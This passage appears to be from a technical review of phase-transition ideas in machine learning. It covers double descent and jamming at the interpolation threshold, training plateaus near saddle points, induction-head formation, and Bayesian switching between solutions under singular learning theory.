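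In the general case, x² becomes a sum of k = |p − n| + 1 squared bell-curve numbers. The average of one over this sum is infinite when k is 1 or 2, and 1/(k − 2) when k is larger. At p = 90, k is 11, so the average is 1/9 for each of the 90 weights, or 10 in total. Moving away from the threshold in either direction adds more squares, which makes the sum less likely to be close to zero.

At p = 99, 100 and 101 the average error is infinite, although almost every individual data set gives a finite one. For large n, the noise contribution depends on p and n only through their ratio, γ = p/n. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it becomes σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold. At γ = 0.9 this is 9σ², compared with 10σ² for 100 examples and 9.1σ² for 1,000. The finite size matters only when γ is within roughly 1/n of 1. Label noise's contribution to the training error falls linearly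 to zero, as σ²(1 − γ). The regression model therefore has a transition with an exact location and known exponents, which no one has proved for 3-SAT.

The exact formulas assume a linear rule, with independent features and noise that are normally distributed. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) found the same behaviour in large models under weaker assumptions, including when the features come from a layer of random, untrained hidden units. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) points out that the simplest linear calculations capture the peak but don't explain why very large models sometimes perform best.

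### Jamming in packed grains

Physicists had meanwhile compared the same threshold to jamming. Loose grains can move past one another, but at a critical density they lock into a rigid solid. In the standard model the grains are frictionless spheres, and the energy is half the sum of their squared overlaps. Packing them is a constraint problem in which the variables are the spheres' continuous positions and no two spheres may overlap.

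At the jamming point, a packing of spheres has exactly N contacts, where N is the total number of the spheres' coordinates. Each contact fixes one distance, which gives one equation, and more than N independent equations generally have no solution. With fewer than N contacts, the spheres could move in some way that leaves all the contact distances unchanged to first order. For spheres, such a sideways movement slightly increases these distances, so the packing would come loose. In three dimensions there are three contacts per sphere, and two spheres share each contact, so each sphere touches six others on average. Ellipses can lock with fewer contacts because the same kind of movement may press them together.

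Franz and Parisi (2015), in *The simplest model of jamming*, treated the perceptron as a packing problem in which the weights are the coordinates of a single particle and each random example is an obstacle it must avoid. With a positive safety margin, the solutions stay connected. At the threshold, the particle touches fewer obstacles than there are weights, and the power laws found in jammed spheres are absent. With a negative margin, each example may fall on the wrong side by a limited amount, and the solutions can split into separate regions. The number of obstacles the particle touches at the threshold then equals the number of weights, and two exponents match the values calculated for spheres in infinitely many dimensions. One exponent describes the number of nearly violated constraints, and the other describes the number of barely violated ones. Franz and Parisi conjectured that a large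 class of such problems would share these exponents.

### Counting violated examples in deep networks

In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) looked for the same transition in networks with several hidden layers. They used the hinge loss, which is zero when the network gets an example right by a set margin and otherwise grows as the square of the shortfall. The formula is the same as for overlapping spheres, with violated examples in place of contacts and examples per parameter in place of density.

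They trained networks with about 8,000 parameters on random inputs with random labels. Up to 2.8 examples per parameter, training satisfied every example. Above 2.9, it left about 0.75 violated examples per parameter, or roughly a quarter of the training set. In between, the runs had not settled after ten million steps. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that they sorted into odd and even, the number of violated examples jumped to about 0.5 per parameter. The number of wrongly classified examples grew smoothly with the loss, because an example can fall short of the margin and still be classified correctly.

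The exponents did not match those of spheres, and they changed with the activation function. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero.

| System | Contacts or violated examples per parameter | Exponent for small gaps | Exponent for small violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Perceptron, negative margin | 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Deep network, ReLU, random data | about 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
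| Deep network, tanh, random data | below 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

Geiger and his co-authors concluded that deep networks jam more like ellipses than like spheres, but they had no theory for the new exponents. Working at the same time, Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), in *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, found the sphere exponents in several two-layer networks whenever the number of contacts equalled the number of weights. Universality therefore holds for only some networks. The ones Franz, Hwang and Urbani studied had few hidden units, and they trained only the first layer.

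The evidence that the jump sharpens with size is also incomplete. For random data, Geiger and his co-authors compared networks of different depths but about the same number of parameters. They showed that, as with grains, the jump becomes very clean when plotted against the loss instead of the number of examples per parameter. But they didn't measure how its width shrinks with size.

### How the threshold moves

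The contact argument also explains why large networks seldom get stuck during training. At a bad minimum, enough violated examples must hold the network in place in directions where the loss would otherwise curve downwards. For ReLU networks, Geiger and colleagues estimated that this takes at least one violated example for every four parameters, so a network with more than four times as many parameters as examples has too few examples to get stuck. The estimate rests on assumptions about curvature that they checked numerically. In their random data, the threshold was much lower, about 0.35 parameters per example.

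With random labels, the number of parameters at the threshold grew in proportion to the number of examples, regardless of depth. The threshold was much lower for handwritten digits and grew more slowly. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) thought it might even approach a fixed value. This would make sense, because a network that can represent the true rule can fit any number of correctly labelled examples. Franz and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, the capacity limit exists only for rules the network cannot learn. Real data may therefore have no critical number of examples per parameter.

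The jamming threshold also shifted slightly with the training method, and in short runs on large data sets, no network fitted all the data. The threshold therefore marks the limit of what a particular training procedure can find, and solutions may exist beyond it. In linear regression, this limit coincides with the point where solutions stop existing, but in SAT the two can be far apart.

### The error peak in deep networks

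Spigler and his co-authors trained networks with five hidden layers on digit data sets of three sizes. As they added parameters, the test error in each case fell, rose to a sharp peak and then slowly fell again. When they divided the number of parameters by its value at the threshold, the peaks lined up. They credit Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe with one of the first observations of such a peak in a nonlinear network, in 2017.

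A follow-up by Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, offers an explanation. Just above the threshold, a network can fit the examples only by a margin that is tiny relative to its outputs. The hinge loss requires a fixed margin, so training scales up the outputs until they reach that margin. If N* is the number of parameters at the threshold, the outputs should grow as 1/(N − N*), which makes them ten times as large at 1% above the threshold as at 10% above. The measurements agreed well with this law. Longer training made the divergence sharper, because a limited training time blurs this transition much as a limited number of atoms blurs the transition in a magnet.

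Error fell beyond the threshold mainly because random differences between training runs became smaller. When the same researchers averaged the outputs of 20 networks started from different random weights, the error on digits was nearly flat from the threshold onwards. They also tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Single networks a little above the threshold classified 67–72% correctly, and the widest ones about 77.5%. Averaging 20 of the smaller networks gave over 80%. Averaging can therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of size.

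Later experiments found the peak in some settings and not in others. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recounts that label noise makes the peak considerably larger. The regression formula explains this, because its noise term is proportional to σ². *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a peak near the threshold for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. On 10,000 handwritten digits, however, accuracy rose from 89.7% in a small network to 95.4% at the threshold and 96.9% far beyond it. According to *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025), the loss function also affects whether a peak appears and what shape it has.

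*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives a threshold for large two-layer networks whose hidden units square the weighted sum of their inputs. This threshold appears to coincide with the error peak. There is still no complete theory for deep nonlinear networks.

### Removing the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the example with one feature, noise then shifts the weight by at most the noise divided by 2√λ. With λ = 0.04 and noise of 0.2, the shift is at most 0.5, and at x = 0.01 it is 0.05, compared with 20 without the penalty. However, the penalty also shrinks the correct part of the weight. Belkin and his co-authors report a result by Hastie and colleagues that the best choice of λ removes the double-descent shape. The penalty works much like the fixed field on the magnet. If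 it grows in proportion to the number of examples, the error curve stays smooth at any problem size.

Stopping early has a similar effect. Spigler and colleagues found that the peak disappeared when they took the lowest test error reached during each run instead of the final one. Averaging over many weight settings can also remove the peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, approximated a Bayesian prediction, which gives more influence to settings that explain the data better, and found no pronounced peak. With random labels in ten classes, the averaged prediction's loss stayed near ln 10, the loss of a model that gives every class the same probability. Ordinary training had about four times that loss at the peak. The peak therefore comes largely from using a single, overconfident fit.

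A second descent in the test error does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) shows that the error can fall, rise and fall again as the regularization strength λ varies in a model of fixed size, when features on different scales each contribute their own U-shaped curve. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) cites experiments with additional peaks beyond the interpolation threshold. To establish the transition, one has to measure the training error or the number of violated examples.

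The jamming comparison is still in use, for example in Li and Goldenfeld (2026), *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*. It is a good description of when training can fit the data, but fitting the data is not a new ability. A network that crosses the threshold on random labels still does no better than chance on new examples. In the regression example, the error is about the same at 90 features, where the program can't fit the data, as at 110, where it can. The binary perceptron's error dropped to zero because the teacher was the only solution left. Here, adding parameters creates more solutions, most of which may be poor, and the result depends on which one training finds. A network can therefore fit all its examples long before it generalises, as happens in grokking.

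## Plateaus and sudden drops of the loss during training

The error peak at the interpolation threshold appears when comparing trained networks of different sizes. Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run, with the network and data fixed. The loss may hardly change for thousands of steps, fall within a few hundred, and then level off again. Each step changes the parameters only slightly, so the sudden drop must come from the way small steps add up. A network with two weights is enough to illustrate how this happens.

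### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is ab times the input. The correct output is s times the input. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the average loss is (s − ab)²/2. Gradient descent moves each weight downhill in proportion to the slope, which gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other one. When both are small, both hardly move, however large the error is. If they start out equal, their product u = ab follows

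du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics. Growth is exponential at first and slows down as u approaches s. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived it for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation functions. The time to get from a starting value u₀ to a value u is

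t = (1/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

With s = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, u reaches one half after about 3.5 units of time. With a starting value of 0.000001 it takes about 6.9. In both cases the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2.

A network with a single weight follows du/dt = 1 − u instead, and its rise from 10% to 90% also takes 2.2. The second layer therefore adds a wait before the rise but doesn't make the rise faster. In a plot of the whole run, a longer wait squeezes the rise into a smaller part of the time axis and makes it look steeper.

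Saxe and his co-authors also give the equation for more layers. With three layers, it becomes du/dt = 3u^(4/3)·(1 − u), and the plateau before the loss drops is much longer.

| Layers of weights | Time to reach one half from 0.001 | Time to reach one half from 0.000001 | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 | 2.0 |

In the two-layer network, the rise lasts 64% as long as the time to reach one half when u starts at 0.001, 32% as long at 10⁻⁶ and 16% as long at 10⁻¹². *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) accordingly describes the transition as arbitrarily sharp. It sharpens as the starting weights shrink, while the number of weights stays at two, so it is no more a collective effect than the runaway activity that two linked nodes could produce in Shrager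 and colleagues' model. Different starting weights can also remove the wait before the rise. In the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits, linear networks with pretrained or random orthogonal starting weights, which keep signals at full strength from layer to layer, took no longer to learn as layers were added.

### From one drop to a staircase

In a larger linear network, the correlations between inputs and outputs split into modes. Each mode links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs and has its own strength. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are small, each mode approximately follows its own logistic curve, and stronger modes rise sooner. When all modes start at 0.000001, those of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half their strength at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. Each has nearly finished rising before the next one starts, so the loss falls in steps with plateaus between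 them. When the modes start at 0.001, the times are 1.0, 1.9 and 3.5, and the steps overlap. In a network with one layer of weights, all modes approach their final strength at the same rate, so the loss does not fall in steps.

Saxe and colleagues used this to model how children learn about living things. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. Until it learns the second distinction, its output for "a salmon can fly" increases, because it has learned that salmon resemble canaries but not how they differ. The error on a single fact can therefore rise while the total loss falls. In the 2013 simulations, a network with tanh activation functions followed nearly the same curves as the linear one, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the task.

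The plateaus occur near saddle points of the loss. At a = b = 0, the slope is zero in every direction. The loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The distance from a saddle point grows exponentially near it, so the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting distance. With three layers, the surface is even flatter around zero, which explains the wait of 99.

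A network near a saddle already has a gentle way down, whereas the magnet in a reversed field has to cross a barrier by chance. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), noise lets gradient methods escape efficiently from saddles that curve downwards in some direction, but the time spent near a saddle can still make up most of the training time.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes how a network's weights, if they start very small, stay near a saddle at zero until they move along an escape direction and the loss drops suddenly. If the resulting network is too simple to fit the data, training approaches another saddle with a lower loss, and this repeats until the fit is good enough. Theorists call this sequence saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Experiments have shown several such plateaus in deep ReLU networks. Researchers have proved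 that the sequence occurs in linear networks and in two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

Biologists have used the same explanation for animal learning. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* models mice that pass through distinct strategies while they learn a task. In the model, learning slows near each saddle, and early choices determine which saddles come next, which could explain why individual mice differ.

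### Plateaus in committee machines

Symmetry also produces saddles. In the committee machine, the network whose hidden units vote on the answer, two hidden units with identical weights receive identical updates and so stay identical. Units that start out nearly identical stay that way for a long time, while the loss plateaus. The small differences between them grow exponentially, and the loss falls once these differences are large enough for the units to specialise. In 1995, the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla worked out equations for this process in networks that have very many inputs and are trained on each example only once.

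The size of the system affects the length of the plateau because it sets the starting distance from the saddle. With N inputs and random starting weights, the units' overlaps with the teacher initially differ by about 1/√N. If these differences grow as e^(λt), where t is the number of examples divided by N, they become large after a time of about (ln N)/(2λ). Going from a thousand inputs to a million doubles the length of the plateau but leaves the length of the drop about the same. The drop becomes shorter relative to the plateau as N grows, but very slowly.

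The end of this plateau is different from the specialisation threshold described earlier, which depends on the amount of data. The two are easy to confuse when a network sees each example once, because training time then equals the number of examples seen. The threshold is found by comparing students that have settled on data sets of different fixed sizes. The plateau occurs while a single student is training, and it can continue after that student has seen enough examples to identify the teacher.

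Training may pass close to a good solution without staying there. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) studied a small model with noisy labels and proved that, under certain conditions, almost all runs end in a solution that fits the noise. They conjecture that both the plateaus and the near-optimal states on the way are saddles.

### Hidden progress in parity learning

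A network can be changing while its loss stays flat. In the sparse parity task, each input is a list of n numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k. Flipping any one of these k numbers reverses the label, so a rule that ignores even one of them is right exactly half of the time. When k is four, a network that has identified three of the numbers is still only 50% accurate.

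The training signal still contains information. For example, with n = 51 and k = 4, a hidden unit with equal positive weights fires when more than half of the inputs are +1. While the network's outputs are close to zero, each step changes a weight in proportion to the average of the label times that weight's input, over the cases in which the unit fires. An exact calculation gives this average a size of about 0.0023 for each of the four relevant inputs and about 0.00015 for each of the others. The relevant weights therefore drift away from the rest at a steady rate, long before the network can compute the product.

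The drift is tiny compared with the chance variation between examples. The unit has to fire on around 190,000 examples before the drift of one relevant weight matches that variation, and on around 1.5 million with 101 inputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues studied this effect in 2022 and called the difference between the two averages a Fourier gap. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports their finding that standard networks learn sparse parities in a number of steps that grows as a power of n, and that this power increases with k. The transition looks sharp, but it results from a gradual amplification of the Fourier gap that is not visible in the loss.

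In this task accuracy is a poor order parameter, because it doesn't show the approaching change that is visible in the weights. The lengthening plateau doesn't establish a phase transition unless the duration of the final drop shrinks relative to the plateau as n increases.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in the training of language models involves a small circuit that repeats patterns. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which run the attention operation side by side. Suppose that "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text and that the current token is "Mrs". An induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer:

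1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position that follows it. The position of "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the current "Mrs", the induction head searches for positions that contain this information. It finds "Dursley" and copies it into the prediction.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identified induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the predicted probability of that token.

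They connected these heads to in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Across 34 transformers of different sizes and designs, this difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, then grew to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 nats means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, compared with about 1.2 times for 0.15 nats.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. Models with a single layer, which cannot combine two heads in sequence, showed none of these changes.

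The predictions changed as expected from the circuit. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier occurrences of the name, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two interventions give stronger evidence than timing alone that induction heads produce in-context learning. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that every head could see a mixture of each token and the one before it, which removes the need for a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning as well, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In the second, they removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

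The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots per training run. They also point out that something else, such as the model learning to combine layers, might have produced both the heads and the other improvements. A constant score also does not prove that the mechanism stays the same for the rest of training.

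They call the event a phase change and tentatively compare it to melting ice. The window looks narrow mainly because training goes on for so long afterwards. When the window ends, it makes up half of the training so far, but it lies only 1–2% of the way through the large models' training. It came at about the same point in training for models of very different sizes, and the experiments don't show it narrowing as the models grow. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that an equation using only batch size (the number of texts per training step) and context size (the length of each text) predicts when the heads form, regardless of model size. The number of parameters therefore doesn't seem to play the role that the number of atoms plays in a magnet.

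The two-weight network suggests a simpler reason for the sudden rise. In that network, each weight's rate of change depends on the other weight. Similarly, the later head in the copying circuit uses information that the earlier head copies, so each head gets a strong training signal only when the other is partly in place. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tests a version of this idea.

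*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction-head circuit into subcircuits and studies how each forms, for example by supplying the network with ready-made earlier heads. The whole circuit formed later when the data had more classes of examples or more labels. These two changes slowed different subcircuits, so several interacting delays produce what appears to be one delayed jump.

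Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. The 2025 experiments varied how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur and how reliably the same second token follows the first. High values of both were sufficient for the heads to form, and a boundary in these two quantities separated data that produced them from data that didn't. This boundary is a more promising place to look for a phase transition than a point in training time, because an experimenter can hold the properties of the data fixed. However, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably, and a boundary alone does not show that the change becomes sharper as any measure of size grows.

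Other internal changes happen before they affect the loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* cites work by Angelica Chen and colleagues in which attention patterns that follow sentence grammar appeared abruptly before the loss dropped.

### A critical step size

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, found a transition during training that does sharpen with size. In their simplest model, the teacher and the student are both matrices with N rows and D columns. The teacher contains a single pattern, and the student starts with random entries of variance σ²/D. With unlimited data, one training step of size ε gives

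new student = (1 − ε) · old student + ε · teacher.

The step shrinks the random part and adds some of the teacher's pattern. To see whether the pattern stands out, one looks at the directions in which the student matrix has the strongest effect. In a large random matrix, the squared strengths of these directions (the eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its transpose) fill a continuous band with a definite upper edge. A weak pattern disappears in this band, while a strong enough one produces a separate value above the edge. With r = N/D, this happens when ε/(1 − ε) exceeds σ·r^(1/4), which gives a critical step size of

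ε_c = σ·r^(1/4) / (1 + σ·r^(1/4)).

For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the critical step size is about 0.46. The order parameter is the squared overlap between the student's strongest direction and the teacher's. In the limit of large matrices, it is zero up to the critical step size and then grows continuously, reaching 0.33 at a step size of 0.5 and 0.74 at 0.6. Park and colleagues tested this with matrices of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 rows. The Binder cumulants crossed at a single step size that matched the theory, and the rescaled curves coincided.

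With smaller steps, the pattern emerges later in the run. The random part shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε at every step, and the separate value appears after

t_c = ln(1 + σ·r^(1/4)) / (−ln(1 − ε))

steps. For the same r and σ, this comes to about 6 steps when ε = 0.1 and about 61 when ε = 0.01.

The loss falls by the same factor of (1 − ε)² at every step, before and after the transition, and has already dropped to about 30% of its starting value when the separate direction appears. The model therefore has a true phase transition with a smooth loss curve, unlike the two-weight network, whose loss drops suddenly without a phase transition.

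Park and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces. The error was low only for a certain range of step sizes and starting variances. Within this range, networks started from different random weights came to share their leading directions. With larger steps, training could still converge, but the leading directions mostly reflected common variation between the photographs. These results resemble the theoretical diagram, though the comparison of sizes covers only the simple model. For nonlinear networks, the calculations are mainly limited to the first step and the first layer.

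### When time can be a control parameter

Time can serve as a control parameter even before the system settles, if one can compare systems of different sizes at the same training time and the change sharpens as they grow. Park and colleagues' model meets both conditions. At any fixed step, the student matrix has a definite large-size limit, and time changes only the balance between pattern and noise. In other models, one may first have to rescale time, for instance by dividing the number of examples by the number of inputs.

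Linear networks also have a threshold for the size of category they can learn at a given level of signal to noise. Saxe and colleagues hid a category in a table of items and features by making certain features more common among certain items. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, at their standard level of signal to noise, the network can learn a category of 40 items with 40 shared features, but it can't learn one of 30 items with 30 shared features, even with more training.

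In the two-weight network, the saddle explains how long the plateau lasts and how fast the loss then drops, and it correctly predicts that the drop comes earlier when the starting weights are larger. Describing the drop as a phase transition adds nothing to this explanation. Free energy is even less suited to describing the drop, because it applies to systems that have reached a steady state. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) successfully applies it to the steady state that training with random batches reaches at different step sizes, but leaves the earlier plateaus to future work.

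## When more data changes which internal solution is favoured

Free energy is a poor guide to the timing of events within a training run, but it can show which of several ways of fitting the data a network's training set favours at a given size. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, and multiplies the probability of each setting by how well that setting predicts the examples. The result, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior. As the number of examples grows, most of the posterior probability can move from one kind of solution to another that works differently inside.

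### What the learning coefficient measures

Let L be the average loss per example, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With n examples, each parameter setting has a weight of e^(−nL) times its prior probability. To compare two kinds of solution, one adds up the weights of all the settings near each of them. The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so the solution with the lower free energy holds more of the posterior. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe derived an approximation for large n:

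free energy ≈ nL + c·ln n.

Here L is the lowest loss near the solution, and c is the solution's learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity. Raising a setting's loss to 1/n above the minimum divides its weight by e, so only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much. If moving one parameter by w raises the loss by w², w has to stay below about n^(−1/2), and the parameter contributes ½ to c. If the loss rises as w⁴ instead, w can be as large as n^(−1/4), and the parameter contributes ¼. A parameter that does not affect the loss contributes nothing to c.

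If none of a model's parameters are redundant, c is half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have redundancies that make c smaller. The two-weight network of the previous section fits its data whenever ab = s, so raising a and lowering b doesn't change any output as long as their product stays the same, and c is ½ instead of 1. Statisticians call models with such redundancies singular, and Watanabe's theory of them is called singular learning theory.

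### A contest between two solutions

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a learning coefficient 5 higher. With n data points, its better fit adds 0.01n to the log odds in its favour, and its complexity subtracts 5 ln n.

| Examples | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity | Odds, complex to simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 1 to 45 billion |
| 3,920 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 1 to 9 |
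| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 4,415 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 9 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 3 × 10²³ to 1 |

The complex solution takes over near n = 4,170, and the odds go from 1:9 to 9:1 over about 500 examples, or 12% of that number. For other values, this fraction is roughly

4.4 / (Δc · (ln n* − 1)),

where Δc is the difference between the learning coefficients and n* is the number of examples at which the odds are even. Making the loss difference ten times smaller postpones the change to about 54,500 examples but only narrows it to 9%. Making both differences ten times larger leaves it near 4,170 and narrows it to about 50 examples, or 1.2%.

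The change therefore has a fixed width in any one network. The number of examples is the control parameter, so it can't also be the system size that grows. A true phase transition needs a series of increasingly large networks in which the two solutions differ by more and more effective parameters. The binary perceptron provides such a series because its energy and entropy both grow in proportion to the number of weights.

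The approximation also omits the term −(m − 1)·ln ln n, where m is another geometric quantity, the multiplicity. A multiplicity of 2 instead of 1 multiplies a solution's weight by ln n, which is about 8 in this example. The full formula also has a remainder that does not grow with n and includes the effect of the prior. If this remainder is 3 higher for the complex solution, the change comes about 340 examples later.

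Chance variation in the data can matter more than either. If the difference in loss between the two solutions varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.1, their total difference over 4,170 examples varies by about 6.5. This shifts the point of change by about 700 examples in either direction, which is more than the width of the change. An average over many data sets would therefore show a much more gradual change than any single data set.

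### Five corners or six

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) introduced a network small enough to test the formula. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analysed a version that receives six numbers, compresses them into two and tries to reconstruct all six. Only one of the six is nonzero in each example. The network represents each input by an arrow in a plane. Six arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the inputs interfere. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which causes this interference.

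Chen and his co-authors proved that the slope of the loss is zero at several arrangements in which the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687. A hexagon represents all six and has a lower loss, 0.0482. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so only 17 directions matter and c = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias (a constant added to the output) can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and c = 7.

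The control parameter is the number of examples, and the order parameter is the share of the posterior near each polygon. The hexagon needs longer arrows and larger biases, which makes it about 16 times less probable than the pentagon under the prior that Chen and colleagues chose. The formula gives even odds between the two at n = 601, or at about 445 if this factor is left out. When they sampled from the posterior for ten data sets at each of a range of sizes, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

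The agreement is impressive for a formula that holds only for large n, but it depends on a convention. The paper's probability model contains a factor of ½ that its loss values leave out, and including that factor would move the prediction to about 1,320. The change is also not very sharp, since by the formula, going from 1:9 to 9:1 takes about 240 examples, or 40% of the number at the crossing. The test did not use a series of larger networks, so it supports the approximation but does not show a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

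Chen and colleagues distinguish such a Bayesian transition, in which the posterior changes with the number of examples, from a dynamical transition, in which a single training run moves from near one solution to near another. They trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss had plateaus at the values for various quadrilaterals and pentagons, and the estimated learning coefficient rose with each drop between plateaus. No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although their formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon at 1,000 examples.

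They conjecture that the reverse does hold, so that a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions lies behind every dynamical one. Ignoring the prior and the other small terms, this means that the learning coefficient rises whenever the loss drops from one plateau to the next. Their calculations supported the conjecture for most of the transitions they saw and were inconclusive for two that would occur at very small n.

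### Position or meaning

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied two competing solutions in a network whose size does grow. The network is a single attention layer that reads two-token sentences, where each token is a list of d random numbers. A teacher produces the correct output by mixing the two tokens. Part of the mixture depends on what the tokens contain (semantic attention) and part only on which comes first (positional attention). The student network has d trainable weights and receives a fixed marker for each position.

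The control parameter is n/d, the number of examples per dimension. The order parameters are the overlap of the student's weights with the teacher's weights and their overlap with the position marker. According to the theory, in the limit where n and d grow together, the training loss has two competing minima: a positional one, where the overlap with the teacher is zero, and a semantic one, where the overlap with the marker is zero. The positional minimum is lower until n/d passes a critical value, after which the semantic minimum is lower. This is plausible because the student already has the marker but must estimate the teacher's d weights from the examples. The switch requires more data when the task is more positional.

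Because both overlaps jump, the switch resembles a first-order transition. But Cui and colleagues did not study a full posterior. They only minimised the training loss (with a penalty on large weights), which corresponds to zero temperature. For a particular data set, the lowest minimum can change abruptly at any size, but in the limit almost all data sets switch at the same n/d. The derivation assumes, without proof, that a message-passing algorithm converges.

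To test the theory, they trained networks with d = 1,000 by gradient descent, starting some at the position marker and others at the teacher's own weights. Losses and overlaps agreed well with the calculation, and further runs with d between 10 and 500 showed less scatter as d grew. These tests confirm that both minima exist and which is lower, but they do not show a network switching from one to the other, because starting at the teacher's weights requires having the solution in advance. From random starts at two examples per dimension, some runs reached the positional minimum, some the semantic one and some neither. At larger d, fewer runs reached the semantic minimum than the positional one.

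Even the semantic minimum does not immediately give the attention layer an advantage. The researchers compared the layer with a linear model that can use only positions. With little data, the linear model had lower error on new examples. In every setting they tried, the attention layer overtook it only at or above the critical n/d.

### Copying the previous token

Lavie and colleagues derived their theory of copying from an actual posterior. In this theory, standard softmax attention has a first-order transition and linear attention has a continuous one. They started with a prior over all the network's weights and calculated the total statistical weight of every attention pattern. By symmetry, the important patterns are mixtures of equal attention to the whole text and attention to only the previous token. The strengths of these two components are the order parameters, and the number of training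 sequences is the control parameter.

The prior penalises copying because it requires larger attention scores. This penalty stays the same as data accumulates, unlike the c·ln n term in Watanabe's formula, while the benefit of fitting the data grows. The theory takes the network's width to infinity first and then the text's length, and it scales down the noise and the typical size of the weights. The free energy is then multiplied by the text length and the scaling factor, so a small advantage for one pattern becomes decisive, as in a large magnet.

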